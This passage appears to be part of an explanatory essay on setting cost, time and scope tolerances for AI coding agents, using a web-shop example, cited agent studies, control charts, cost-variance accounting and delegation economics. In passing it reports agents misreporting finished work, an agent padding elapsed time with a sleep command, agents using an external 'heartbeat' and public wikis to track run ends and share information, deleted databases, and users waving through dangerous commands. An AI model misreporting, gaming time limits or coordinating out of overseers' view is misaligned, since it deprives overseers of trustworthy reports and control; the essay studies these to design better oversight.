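These shares don't show how common each failure is. People have more reason to post about an agent that deletes a database than one that asks a needless question, so 276 reports against 81 don't prove that agents ask too rarely. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read about five of the categories and said whether they had encountered them. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with the Reddit counts (rank correlation 0.03), though only 14 to 17 people judged each category. Users rated more serious failures as harder to notice, which is a good reason to have software watch for breaches.

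Some of these complaints would show up in simple measurements. An agent that keeps running without making progress uses up time and usually money. But an agent could convert all 40 of the web shop's files on time and within budget by a method its owner had rejected, and the figures for cost, time and files converted would not show that it had departed from the plan.

### What each measure counts

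| Measure | How a program can count it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Add up the price of each call to the model and of anything the agent buys | Whether the work is any good; a flat subscription may give a single run no price of its own |
| Tokens | Add up the figures that the model's provider reports for each call | Differences in price between kinds of token |
| Elapsed time | Run a clock that the agent can't change | Whether the agent was working or waiting |
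| Actions | Count the commands and other uses of tools | How much each action costs, and how much harm it could do |
| Files or lines changed | Compare the files before and after | How important each change is; changes outside the files, such as in a database |
| Systems or people contacted | Log each address, account or recipient | What the agent sent, and where it went next |

Providers bill for a model by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that output usually costs the most per token, because the model has to generate it one token at a time. New input costs less, and input that the provider has already processed and stored costs least. An agent sends most of its history back to the model with every call, so this stored input piles up. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs they analysed,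 it accounted for more of the bill than any other kind of token.

Using fewer tokens can cost more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 per cent of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8 per cent, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing information. Token count and cost stay much closer when the model and the price list don't change. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which covers 2,700 runs of a single model, treats them as nearly equivalent. A user who cares about her bill should probably still set the limit in dollars.

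An agent may also spend more through its actions than on running the model. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the budget an agent uses for computing from the budget its actions commit, such as money for stock. An agent could use 30 cents' worth of tokens to place a $5,000 order, so an agent that can buy things needs a separate limit on purchases.

Elapsed time is easy to measure from outside but hard to interpret. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63 per cent of its runs within 5 per cent of the requested time. But in 14 of the 158 runs with classifiable transcripts, it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Those runs might look normal under a time tolerance. A time limit must also specify whether waiting for the user counts. If the agent stops to ask a question while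 the web shop's owner is in a two-hour meeting, it could breach a three-hour limit without doing three hours' work.

Counting actions has a similar problem, since reading a file and deleting a database are one action each. The count also does not track cost reliably. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that when the code in one set of tasks was rewritten without changing its behaviour, an agent using the model Claude Opus took 19.7 per cent fewer steps but its costs rose by 4.5 per cent.

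The number of lines changed is an equally poor guide to how much a change matters. Software that tidies code layout may harmlessly alter thousands of lines, while a one-line mistake in the checkout could charge every customer the wrong price.

An agent's contact with outside systems can matter even when it barely affects any other measure. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. These agents had used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end, and public wikis to share information with one another. Neither activity would necessarily have added much to a run's cost or duration.

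### Why scope is different from cost

Unlike cost, which is a quantity, scope is the set P of items the agent may change. If C is the set of items it does change, the agent breaches scope when C contains anything that isn't in P, regardless of the size of C.

Suppose the agent changes 50 files instead of the planned 40, all in the checkout and catalogue folders, where the owner had allowed it to work. That is 25 per cent over the plan, but she might be content to read about the extra ten after her meeting. Now suppose it changes the 40 planned files and one more, in a folder that holds the passwords for the shop's payment system. A percentage tolerance on the number of files would treat this as the smaller problem, because it is only 2.5 per cent over, but she would probably be much more upset about it.

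It makes sense to set a tolerance for extra dollars because dollars are interchangeable, but files are not. The web shop's plan could include a tolerance on the number of files, but that can't replace a list of folders. California's car-repair law likewise protects an itemised list of parts separately from the total price.

Listing what is permitted is also safer than listing what is forbidden. The owner banned the agent from live data but may not have thought of the folder of passwords, which a list of permitted folders would exclude anyway.

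A program can compare each file name with the list before it lets the agent make the change, and this needs no forecast. The check can miss changes, though, because an agent can run a listed script that changes unlisted files. Editing a permitted file can also have effects elsewhere. If the checkout folder contains settings that the whole shop uses, an authorised edit there could break the catalogue.

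### Forecasting the final cost

For quantities such as money, project managers have a simple formula based on earned value, which is the approved budget for the work finished so far:

forecast final cost = approved budget / (value of work done / money spent)

The web shop's plan allows $20 for 40 files, or 50 cents each. If the agent has finished 10 files and spent $7, the value of the work done is $5. The ratio of that value to the spending is 5/7, or about 0.71. Dividing the $20 budget by this ratio gives a forecast total of $28, which is 40 per cent over budget.

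With a tolerance of 25 per cent, the limit is $25. A rule with a forecast trigger fires now, when the agent has spent $7 and still has 30 files to convert. At 70 cents a file, a rule based on actual spending would not fire until the agent had finished 35 files.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work will cost as much, relative to its budget, as the work already done. This is often wrong. Suppose 30 of the files are easy and cost 30 cents each, while the other 10 are hard and cost $1.10 each. The total is exactly $20, but the forecast after 10 files depends on where the agent starts:

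| Order | Spent after 10 files | Forecast | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy files first | $3 | $12 | $20 |
| Hard files first | $11 | $44 | $20 |

A missed overrun is worse than the false alarm at $44. If the hard files cost $2.10 each, the job will cost $30, but an agent that starts with the easy files will look well under budget for most of the run. The forecast passes $25 only after file 37, when the agent has spent $23.70.

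The owner could improve the forecast by budgeting 30 cents for each easy file and $1.10 for each hard one. The rule would then trigger after file 34, at $17.40. But this works only if someone can tell beforehand which files are hard, and people are not very good at that. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that experts had rated by how long a developer would need to solve them. The ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens the agents used. Nearly 7 per cent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

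Spending may be uneven even if all the files are equally hard. An agent might spend $2 reading the code before it converts anything and then 45 cents on each file. The job will cost $20, but after 10 files the agent has spent $6.50 and the forecast is $26, which is enough to trigger a false alarm. By file 20 the forecast has fallen to $22. A rule could avoid most such alarms by waiting until the agent has done a reasonable share of the work, but its warnings would come later.

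Growing context has the opposite effect. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, show how text that an agent picks up early makes every later call more expensive. If the agent's first n calls add g tokens to its history and m more calls follow, those later calls have to process an extra

m × g

tokens of input. Ten calls that add 20,000 tokens, followed by 30 more calls, therefore lead to 600,000 extra tokens. Much of this may be cheap stored input, and an agent tool can shorten the history, but otherwise the later files will tend to cost more than the formula predicts.

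The formula also needs an accurate count of finished work. Mittal and colleagues also found 679 reports of agents misreporting what they had done. If the web shop's agent claims 10 finished files but only 8 pass their tests, the value of the work done is $4 and the forecast should be $35. It would be safer for the surrounding program to run the tests and count the files that pass.

### How much the same task can vary

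Two runs of the same agent on the same task can cost quite different amounts, because the model may choose different steps each time. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem, and the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found large differences between repeated runs.

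If a typical run of the web shop's conversion costs $20, four runs whose costs differ by a factor of two might range from about $14 to $28. A forecast of $28 may therefore reflect only bad luck. The rule should still trigger, because the owner has to pay the $28 either way, even though a Shewhart control limit would allow for such variation.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce better work. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the second-cheapest run of a problem was slightly more likely to succeed than the cheapest, but the two more expensive runs brought little further improvement. Agents in the expensive runs more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* cites earlier research in which failed attempts used about four times as many resources as successful ones. When a run breaches its cost limit, the approver has reason to ask whether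 the agent is stuck as well as whether the job deserves more money.

### Forecasts before the work starts

The web shop's baseline of $20 and 3 hours came from the agent's own plan. There is good evidence that such estimates are unreliable, and that agents tend to underestimate token use and overestimate time.

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to estimate their token use before starting each problem. The agents could inspect the code first but not attempt a fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All eight models generally underestimated their use. Making the estimate cost GPT-5.2 less than 6 per cent of the cost of the task, but it cost two older Claude models more than twice the cost of the task. These estimates might identify jobs likely to be expensive, but they are too rough to serve as a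 budget.

For time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested more recent models on 222 tasks in coding, computer use and research. They asked each model for a forecast and then timed it in a separate run with no time limit:

| Model | Typical error | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 times | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 times | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6 times | 63% |

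The researchers timed each task only once per model, so some of the error is ordinary variation between runs. Sol's errors were fairly consistent. Its forecasts were about three times too long on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), an earlier study, found that GPT-5's median forecast on 68 short tasks was about six times too long. On six longer tasks that required tools, the models' forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned from text how long tasks take people but have no direct knowledge of their own speed.

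If an agent's own estimates become the baseline, the cost limit will therefore tend to trigger too often and the time limit too rarely. Suppose an agent forecasts 3 hours for a job that normally takes it 1 hour. With a tolerance of 25 per cent, it could run for 3 hours and 45 minutes, almost four times as long as normal, before breaching the limit.

Agents are also too confident that they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 per cent on average, but it solved only 22 per cent of the tasks. When it reviewed the finished work, it still put the chance that its solutions were correct at 77 per cent. A user who approves a plan partly because the agent sounds confident is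 therefore relying on weak evidence.

### Forecasts during the run

An agent has more information once it has started a task, but doesn't always use that information well. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, online research, software problems and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time and asked how much more of its budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

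The models were too optimistic in all four settings. On the software problems, their ranges contained the true figure in 6.5 to 44.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model, even though the researchers counted only runs that eventually succeeded. In runs that were going to fail, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Most of the change in their judgement came in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little.

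Although the warnings came late, stopping each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Asking the user at that point, instead of stopping the run, might preserve some of those successes.

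In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the models with a straight-line forecast, which assumed spending would continue at the same average rate. This is close to the earned-value formula, with turns in place of finished files. The models were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would need, but for money the straight line was often about as good. Every warehouse run lasted exactly 12 turns, which helped the straight-line forecast, and many coding tasks have no such fixed length. The web shop's plan has a similar advantage because it lists 40 files.

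An agent's falling confidence may not be a useful sign of failure either. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their probability of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 to 37 and then 17 per cent, while its actual success rate was 27 per cent. The estimates fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed. A rule that escalated whenever the agent's confidence dropped below 50 per cent would have interrupted both successful and failed runs.

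A separate program can predict an agent's token use better than the agent can, if it has learned from enough earlier runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast, a statistical predictor, on runs by six models on a total of 240 tasks. On software problems with GPT-5.4, its average error before a run began was 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 for the agent's own estimate. During the run, when it was predicting only the remaining tokens, its average error fell to 80,000, against 126,000 for the agent. Part of that fall happens automatically as less work remains, but this doesn't explain why TokenCast's lead over the agent grew from 8,000 tokens to 46,000.

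TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the true figure 90 per cent of the time. In a test on repeated runs, its ranges contained the true figure 82 per cent of the time before the start and 91 per cent during the run, compared with 53 and 77 per cent for the agent's own ranges. A range like this would let a rule specify the probability of a breach, which PRINCE2 leaves vague. For example, the web shop's owner could ask the agent to report when there is a 50 per cent chance of passing $25, instead of relying on a single forecast.

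The earlier runs can be difficult to get. On kinds of task that weren't in its training data, TokenCast's error during a run was 47 per cent larger than that of the agent's own forecasts, but 15 per cent smaller after training on 20 tasks of the new kind. A company that converts code every week could collect 20 examples fairly quickly, but the owner of a small web shop may convert code only once.

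## How wide should a tolerance be?

The right width for a tolerance depends mainly on the burden of asking the approver and the harm from carrying on when the approver would have refused. Anyone who can roughly estimate both can calculate a limit instead of guessing one.

### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Let A be the cost of asking the user a question, L the loss if the agent continues when she would have refused, and p the probability that she would agree. Asking costs A whatever she answers. Continuing without asking costs (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when

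A < (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p < 1 − A / L

The figures in this example are invented. The web shop's owner values her time at $60 an hour. A question takes her three minutes, so A is $3, and undoing unwanted work takes half an hour, so L is $30. The cut-off is 1 − 3/30 = 0.9, so the agent should ask whenever the chance that she would agree is below 90 per cent.

To turn this into a tolerance, someone has to estimate how quickly her agreement falls as the cost rises. Suppose that

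p = 1 − 0.4x

where x is the overrun as a fraction of the budget. She is then 96 per cent likely to accept an overrun of 10 per cent, and 80 per cent likely to accept one of 50 per cent. Her agreement reaches 90 per cent when x is 0.25. The tolerance is therefore 25 per cent, and the agent should ask once it forecasts a total above $25 on her $20 budget.

The result depends heavily on all of these guesses. If her agreement fell twice as fast, the tolerance would be 12.5 per cent. If a question cost $6 because it interrupted her meeting, the tolerance would be 50 per cent. For a folder of payment passwords, L might be $3,000, which would raise the cut-off to 99.9 per cent. The agent would then have to be almost certain of her agreement before continuing, so there would be practically no tolerance.

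A fixed loss of $30 is also too simple for money, because the more an agent spends on unwanted work, the more the owner loses. The table compares three assumptions about the loss, using the same formula for her agreement:

| Loss if she would have refused | Tolerance if a question costs $3 | Tolerance if a question costs $6 |
|---|---|---|
| $30, whatever the overrun | 25% | 50% |
| $12 for every 10 per cent of overrun | 25% | 35% |
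| $30, plus $12 for every 10 per cent of overrun | 15% | 25% |

In the last row, the agent should ask when 0.4x × (30 + 120x) is more than 3, which happens once the overrun passes about 15 per cent. A busy approver has less reason to widen the tolerance when the loss grows with the overrun. Doubling the cost of a question doubles the tolerance in the first row but raises it by only about two fifths in the second.

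The basic rule assumes that the person who answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one. If the senior is right with probability q, and finishing the task alone would cost the junior a further R, the junior should hand over when its confidence is below

q − A / L + R / L

When q is 0.95 and almost no work is left, the cut-off in the web-shop example falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the tolerance widens to 37.5 per cent. If $1.50 of work remains, the cut-off returns to 0.90, because handing over saves that money. If the owner can only approve or refuse, she saves the money only by refusing, so it belongs in L. In both cases, there is more reason to ask early in a task than near its end.

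### What language models do with the same choice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models follow this cut-off. In their model, an agent predicts what a person would decide, estimates the probability that it is right, and either acts on the prediction or escalates. Escalating takes some of the person's time, which counts as a loss of A. A wrong action causes a larger loss, L, and a correct action causes none. They prove that 1 − A/L is the only cut-off that minimises the expected loss if the agent's estimates are accurate, and that any consistent bias in those estimates increases the loss. An agent that overrates its chances by 10 percentage points behaves as if its cut-off were 10 points too low.

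The researchers drew their tasks from five large sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. The fifth set, a side check, was about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The models escalated 68 to 100 per cent of those dilemmas.

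In the main tests, each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model, including how often that model was right for similar cases. The language model made its prediction and then, in a second message, chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy in the hint varied, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. They treated this as the model's implicit threshold:

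| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100 per cent means the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. Such a figure is possible because the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's choices.

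If an error is four times as bad as a question, the best threshold is 75 per cent, and none of the eight models came within 5 percentage points of it. But the researchers hadn't told the models how bad errors were in these runs, so a threshold of 91 per cent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The differences between the models are more worrying. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad. OpenAI makes both, and a user who switched between them would get very different behaviour from the same instructions. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

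The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred these estimates from each model's escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent against an actual 78, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loans and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

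The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds of two models. They told each model that an error cost four times as much as escalating, let it reason at greater length before answering, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the choice with the lower expected cost:

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
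| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even with both, Qwen3.5-9B made the wrong choice about one time in five. The researchers trained it further on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting, and compared it with the cost of escalating. After this training, it chose correctly in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, including the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

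That success depended on the hint, because training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge how likely it was to be right. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75 and 85 per cent, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. It still made the right choice in about 84 per cent of cases overall, because almost any estimate leads to the same choice when the penalties are extreme. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question, it chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

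On a long coding task, an agent rarely has a reliable hint of this kind. A numerical tolerance partly avoids the problem because the owner estimates beforehand which overruns she would accept, and a program only has to compare a forecast with the $25 limit. The study covers only yes-or-no decisions with known, fixed costs, and several of its models are small, so its exact thresholds may be a poor guide to the larger models that do most long tasks.

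### False alarms

A narrow tolerance catches trouble sooner but raises more false alarms. This trade-off is easy to calculate for Shewhart's control limits, which are set three standard deviations either side of the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a stable process gives a reading outside the limits with a probability of 0.0027. JMP's statistical software guide, *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, converts this to one false alarm in about 370 readings (1/0.0027).

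The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of readings, and an agent's run can produce many. If a program checked the cost of each of the web shop's 40 files against limits at three standard deviations, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9973⁴⁰, or about 10 per cent. With limits at two standard deviations, it would be about 85 per cent. Both figures assume that the files' costs are independent.

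Adding more tolerances has the same effect. PRINCE2 has seven kinds, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

To bring the total back to 5 per cent, each tolerance would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7 per cent. For normally distributed measurements, that means making every limit roughly 37 per cent wider. But the seven tolerances are not independent. A delay usually costs money, so the time and cost alarms tend to sound together, and the true total with the original limits would lie between 5 and 30 per cent. It still makes sense to combine alarms that have the same cause into one question.

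An unnecessary question about a plan is one the owner would have said yes to. This differs slightly from a false alarm on a control chart, because she has to pay for an overrun even when only bad luck caused it. The basic rule produces many unnecessary questions by design. With a cut-off of 0.9, she would say yes to nine out of ten questions asked exactly at the limit, but they would still be worth asking because the one she says no to saves her $30.

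### Small deviations that add up

Widening a limit reduces false alarms but lets small, persistent deviations through. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, adding more warning signs inside the limits catches small shifts sooner but also makes false alarms much more frequent. The usual remedy is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up deviations and was introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954.

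Suppose, with invented figures again, that an agent does a similar job for the shop every week. The job normally costs $20, with a standard deviation of $2, so an upper limit set three standard deviations above normal is $26. A common version of the CUSUM chart allows for half a standard deviation above the normal cost, here $1. So each week the program subtracts $21 from the cost and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it goes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes five standard deviations, or $10.

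| Week | Cost | Cost minus $21 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | $22 | $1 | $3 |
| 3 | $24 | $3 | $6 |
| 4 | $20 | −$1 | $5 |
| 5 | $25 | $4 | $9 |
| 6 | $23 | $2 | $11 |

No single week reached $26, but the running total passed $10 in week 6. A second running total can detect unusually low costs in the same way.

JMP compares the average number of readings each chart needs to raise an alarm:

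| Change in the average, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

If the weekly job's cost rose from $20 to $21, a three-sigma limit would on average take almost three years to catch it, and the CUSUM chart about nine months. The CUSUM chart also has fewer false alarms. A Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so there is a case for using both.

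Whoever sets up the chart still has to decide how much drift matters. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the drift one wants to catch. So the $1 allowance suits a rise of $2 a week, and a 50-cent allowance would suit a rise of $1. The shop's owner might not care about an extra dollar a week, but a company with 500 such jobs probably would.

A tolerance on a plan's total cost limits the sum of small deviations within that plan, but not their sum across successive plans. This is how defence programmes could once grow by 14 per cent a year without triggering a report. A running total that isn't reset with each new baseline would catch such growth.

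### When a cost variance is worth investigating

Accountants worked on the same problem decades before AI agents existed. A cost variance is the difference between an actual cost and the expected one, and a manager must decide which variances to investigate. Kaplan (1975), in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances*, sorted the available rules by whether they used one observation or several, and by whether they considered the costs and benefits of investigating.

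The simplest rules ignore both ordinary variation and the costs and benefits of investigating. Koehler's *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control* reports that many accountants treated a variance of 10 per cent as significant, but chose such percentages by intuition and experience. Control charts allow for ordinary variation, but *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* criticised them for leaving out the cost of an investigation and the value of a correction.

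Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke had already proposed a rule in 1961 that includes both. As Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, describes it, a manager should investigate when

C < (1 − p) × L

where C is the cost of investigating, L is the benefit of correcting a faulty process, and p is the probability that the process is working normally. This is the same inequality as the basic rule for asking a user, with a different meaning for p.

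Dyckman objected in 1969 that this rule ignored what experienced managers already knew about how often a process goes wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large variance is ten times as likely when a process is faulty as when it is normal. If the process is faulty one month in 50, the variance raises the chance of a fault to 17 per cent. If it is faulty one month in five, the chance rises to 71 per cent. A manager for whom an investigation costs a quarter of what a correction is worth should investigate the same variance in the second case but not in the first.

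Later models also considered future months, which made them much harder to use, and it isn't clear that the extra effort was worthwhile. Gribbin describes a 1976 simulation in which Magee compared seven rules, including a benchmark that assumed perfect knowledge, by the total cost of investigations and operations. The best of the other six was a complex model that Kaplan had published in 1969, but it didn't do much better than investigating every cost more than two standard deviations above the standard. In a 1978 field experiment, Jacobs compared six models and also found no clear winner. An approver who sets a sensible, simple limit probably doesn't lose much by ignoring the more elaborate models.

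Hoang and Quick (1993), in *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, interviewed Pentagon and defence contractor staff about the thresholds above which a contractor had to explain a variance in writing. None of them used a theoretical model to set thresholds, and many seemed unaware that such models existed. They relied on judgement or copied the thresholds from an earlier contract. The sample was small and mostly limited to one Air Force base. In a 1984 survey of 12 contractors and 12 programme offices, contractors complained that they had to write so many explanations that little time was left for the work. Government staff were less concerned about the thresholds than about the poor quality of the explanations, which may have been poor because contractors had to write so many.

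Hoang and Quick also cite a survey from around 1980 in which 39 per cent of 74 responses reported the same threshold for monthly and cumulative variances. Using the same threshold for both is hard to justify statistically. If spending is steady and the monthly variations are independent, the cumulative percentage after 12 months varies only 1/√12, or about 29 per cent, as much as the monthly percentage. Random variation that rarely exceeds a 10 per cent limit on the cumulative figure could therefore exceed it in many individual months. By the same reasoning, a tolerance for one file should be wider, as a percentage, than a tolerance for all 40.

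### Why a cap suits a delegate who wants to spend more

The basic rule treats every overrun as something the user might accept or refuse, but it doesn't account for a delegate who may prefer to spend more than the user would. Economists call this the delegation problem, in which the delegate knows more about the work than the approver but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström posed it in 1977, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reviews the research that followed.

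Suppose the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $30. A freelance programmer can find out the right amount by reading the code, but the owner can't. The programmer also likes to polish his work, so he always prefers to spend $2 more than the owner would want. If she asks him for the right figure, he will exaggerate it. She can instead decide in advance which amounts he may choose.

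It is easier to find her best choice if the range runs from 0 to 1. Let θ be the right amount and b the extra that the programmer wants, so that he would choose θ + b. Under a cap of c, he spends θ + b if that is allowed and c if it isn't. The cap therefore affects him only when θ is above c − b. Raising or lowering it makes no difference in the other cases, so the best cap is the average of the right amounts in the cases it affects:

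c = ((c − b) + 1) / 2

which gives

c = 1 − b

In the example, b is 0.2 and the best cap is 0.8, or $28. When the right amount is below $26, the programmer overspends by $2. When it is between $26 and $30, he spends $28, which is the average of the amounts she would want in that range. She accepts that he will sometimes have too little, because a cap of $30 would let him overspend too often.

The next table compares this cap with two simpler choices, a fixed budget of $25 and complete freedom. It gives the typical error in dollars, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

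| Extra the programmer wants | Best cap | Error with a fixed $25 | Error with no limit | Error with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $29 | $2.89 | $1.00 | $0.93 |
| $2 | $28 | $2.89 | $2.00 | $1.71 |
| $3 | $27 | $2.89 | $3.00 | $2.32 |
| $5 | $25 | $2.89 | $5.00 | $2.89 |

If the programmer wants to spend only $1 more than the owner does, almost all the benefit comes from letting him use what he knows, and the cap adds little. If he wants to spend $3 more, giving him complete freedom is slightly worse for her than fixing the budget, but a cap is better than both. If he wants to spend $5 more, which is half the width of the range, he always spends up to the cap, so she gains nothing by delegating.

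Holmström proved that no other set of permitted amounts does better than a cap in this uniform case. A minimum would not help, since the programmer never wants to spend too little. Forbidding some amounts in the middle would usually make him choose a higher amount or a lower one that fits badly. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted decisions under more general conditions and found that a single continuous range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

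A cap isn't always best, however. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example, restated here in dollars, in which the right amount is either $24 or $29, with equal probability, and the programmer always wants to spend $1 more than that. If the owner permits only $24 or $29, the programmer chooses $24 for the small job, because $29 is too far from the $25 he wants, and $29 for the large one. The owner gets the right amount both times. No cap can achieve this, because one high enough for the large job lets him spend $25 on the small one. When an approver knows that a job comes in only a few sizes, a short list of fixed prices may work better than a tolerance.

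Jia also considers an approver who knows only the average of the right amount and wants the best worst-case result. For this approver, choosing the cap at random from a suitable range beats any fixed cap. A random cap would be hard to explain to a contractor, though, and Jia acknowledges that such lotteries are uncommon.

Laussel and Long (2019), who studied limits on politicians, found that the range should be wider when circumstances are more uncertain. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that one cap for everyone is still best when the approver doesn't know how biased each delegate is, provided that large errors hurt the approver enough. Ball and Gao study a delegate who has to make an effort to learn the right amount. A low cap gives the delegate less reason to make that effort, so the best cap is often higher than 1 − b. Forbidding the amounts around the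 one the delegate would choose without research can also help.

Unlike a tolerance, the cap in these models is a hard limit, because the delegate can't come back and ask for more. If the programmer can show the owner why a job needs $30, she can set the first limit lower without losing the jobs that need the money. The programmer also can't influence the range of $20 to $30 in the model, whereas a real contractor might pad the estimate.

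The mathematics applies to an AI agent even if it has no desire to spend money, as long as it consistently does more than the user would choose, such as adding features nobody requested. A user with records of earlier runs could estimate b by comparing what the agent spent with what she would have approved. She would need more than a few runs, because agents' costs also vary a good deal by chance.

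### How people respond to frequent questions

So far, each question has cost a fixed $3. The real cost per question probably rises with the number of questions, because people give each one less attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent that traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file.

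Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

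People who approve 97 per cent of commands may still be reading them, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. The rate also doesn't show that the agent asks too often. By the basic rule, a question with a 97 per cent chance of a yes is still worth asking if wrongly continuing would do more than about 33 times as much harm as the interruption. That could easily be true of deleting a database, but not of listing the files in a folder.

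Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic describes in the same article. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

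This changes the basic rule considerably. If d is the share of unacceptable steps that the user notices when asked, a question prevents only that share of the harm, and the cut-off becomes

p < 1 − A / (d × L)

With a d of 1, the web shop's cut-off is 0.9, as before. With a d of 0.136, it falls to about 0.26, and the tolerance grows from 25 to about 184 per cent. When d is below 0.1, no question that costs $3 is worth asking. A click made without reading costs much less than $3, so a program might still justify asking. But each careless click may also make the next question less useful, which the formula leaves out.

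The 13.6 per cent may not apply directly to the shop's owner. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. They were reviewing commands, which may be harder to judge than a new price. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the number of earlier requests at random. If it didn't, the fall to 5 per cent may partly reflect the kind of tester who clicks through 50 requests quickly. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most of these questions with its own automated check, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

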